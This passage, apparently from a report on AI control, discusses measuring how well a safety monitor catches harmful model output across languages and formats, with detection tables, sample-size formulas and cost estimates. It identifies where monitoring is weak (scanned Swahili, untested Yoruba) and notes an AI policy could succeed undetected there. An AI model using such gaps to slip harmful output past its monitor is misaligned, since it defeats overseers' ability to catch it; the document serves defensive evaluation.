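| English, plain text | 380 of 400 (92–97%) | 20 of 1,000 (1–3%) | 90% |
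| Swahili, plain text | 164 of 200 (76–87%) | 60 of 1,000 (5–8%) | 78% |
| Swahili, scanned page | 12 of 20 (39–78%) | 5 of 50 (4–21%) | 70% |
| Yoruba, plain text | Not tested | Not tested | 55% |

The detection rate is 90% when the three tested channels are pooled, but only 60% for scanned Swahili. The true rate for scanned Swahili could be below 40%, so the operator should collect more cases before relying on the monitor. The last column matters because whether the policy succeeds undetected depends on its own ability as well as the monitor's. That column also makes the Yoruba row more worrying, since the policy can do useful work in a channel where nobody has tested the monitor.

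A full table would add the monitor's version and threshold, the date of the test, and whether native speakers or a translation model wrote the cases. For scanned pages and audio, it should also give the share of cases in which the harmful part remained after conversion to text. Otherwise the operator cannot tell whether to replace the monitor or the conversion software.

The number of harmful cases that a channel needs depends on the expected recall r and the acceptable margin of error h:

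n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / h²

| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 60% | 93 | 369 | 1,025 |

A margin of five points is a reasonable target for a rare language and requires roughly 140 to 370 harmful cases. The smallest samples in the table need a more exact method than this formula. Measuring false positive rates takes more cases because a one-point difference affects so many people. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless cases, though the operator may be able to draw these from ordinary use.

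Some existing tests are large enough, but the largest do not always cover the languages that most need testing. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language. According to Zhang and colleagues, XSafety has about 28,000 prompts across ten languages, which is enough for each language as a whole but leaves only about 200 per language for each of its 14 categories of harm. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts, all in five high-resource European languages.

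Related cases provide less information than the formula assumes. If each original request produces m cases whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The 352 unsafe steps in LinguaGuardBench come from at most 58 instructions, or about six steps each. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 100 independent cases. Adding new requests therefore provides more information than adding steps from the same ones.

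The lowest score in a long table is probably partly due to bad luck. An operator who finds a very weak channel should retest it on new cases before paying for a remedy, but treat it as weak in the meantime.

Testing one language is fairly cheap. If a native speaker needs ten minutes to write and label a case, 140 harmful cases take about 23 hours. At the $19 to $54 an hour that the RTP-LX team paid, they would cost $440 to $1,260. Covering all 119 languages that Qwen3Guard lists would cost roughly $50,000 to $150,000 for plain text, and a second annotator would double the cost. Each additional format would need its own cases.

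Publishing the full table would help customers who write in languages the monitor handles poorly, but it would also show attackers where to try, and later models might learn it from their training data. A developer could instead publish the average and the worst result without naming the worst channel, and give the full table to auditors. Speakers of the affected language would then not know how well the monitor works for them unless the developer told them separately.
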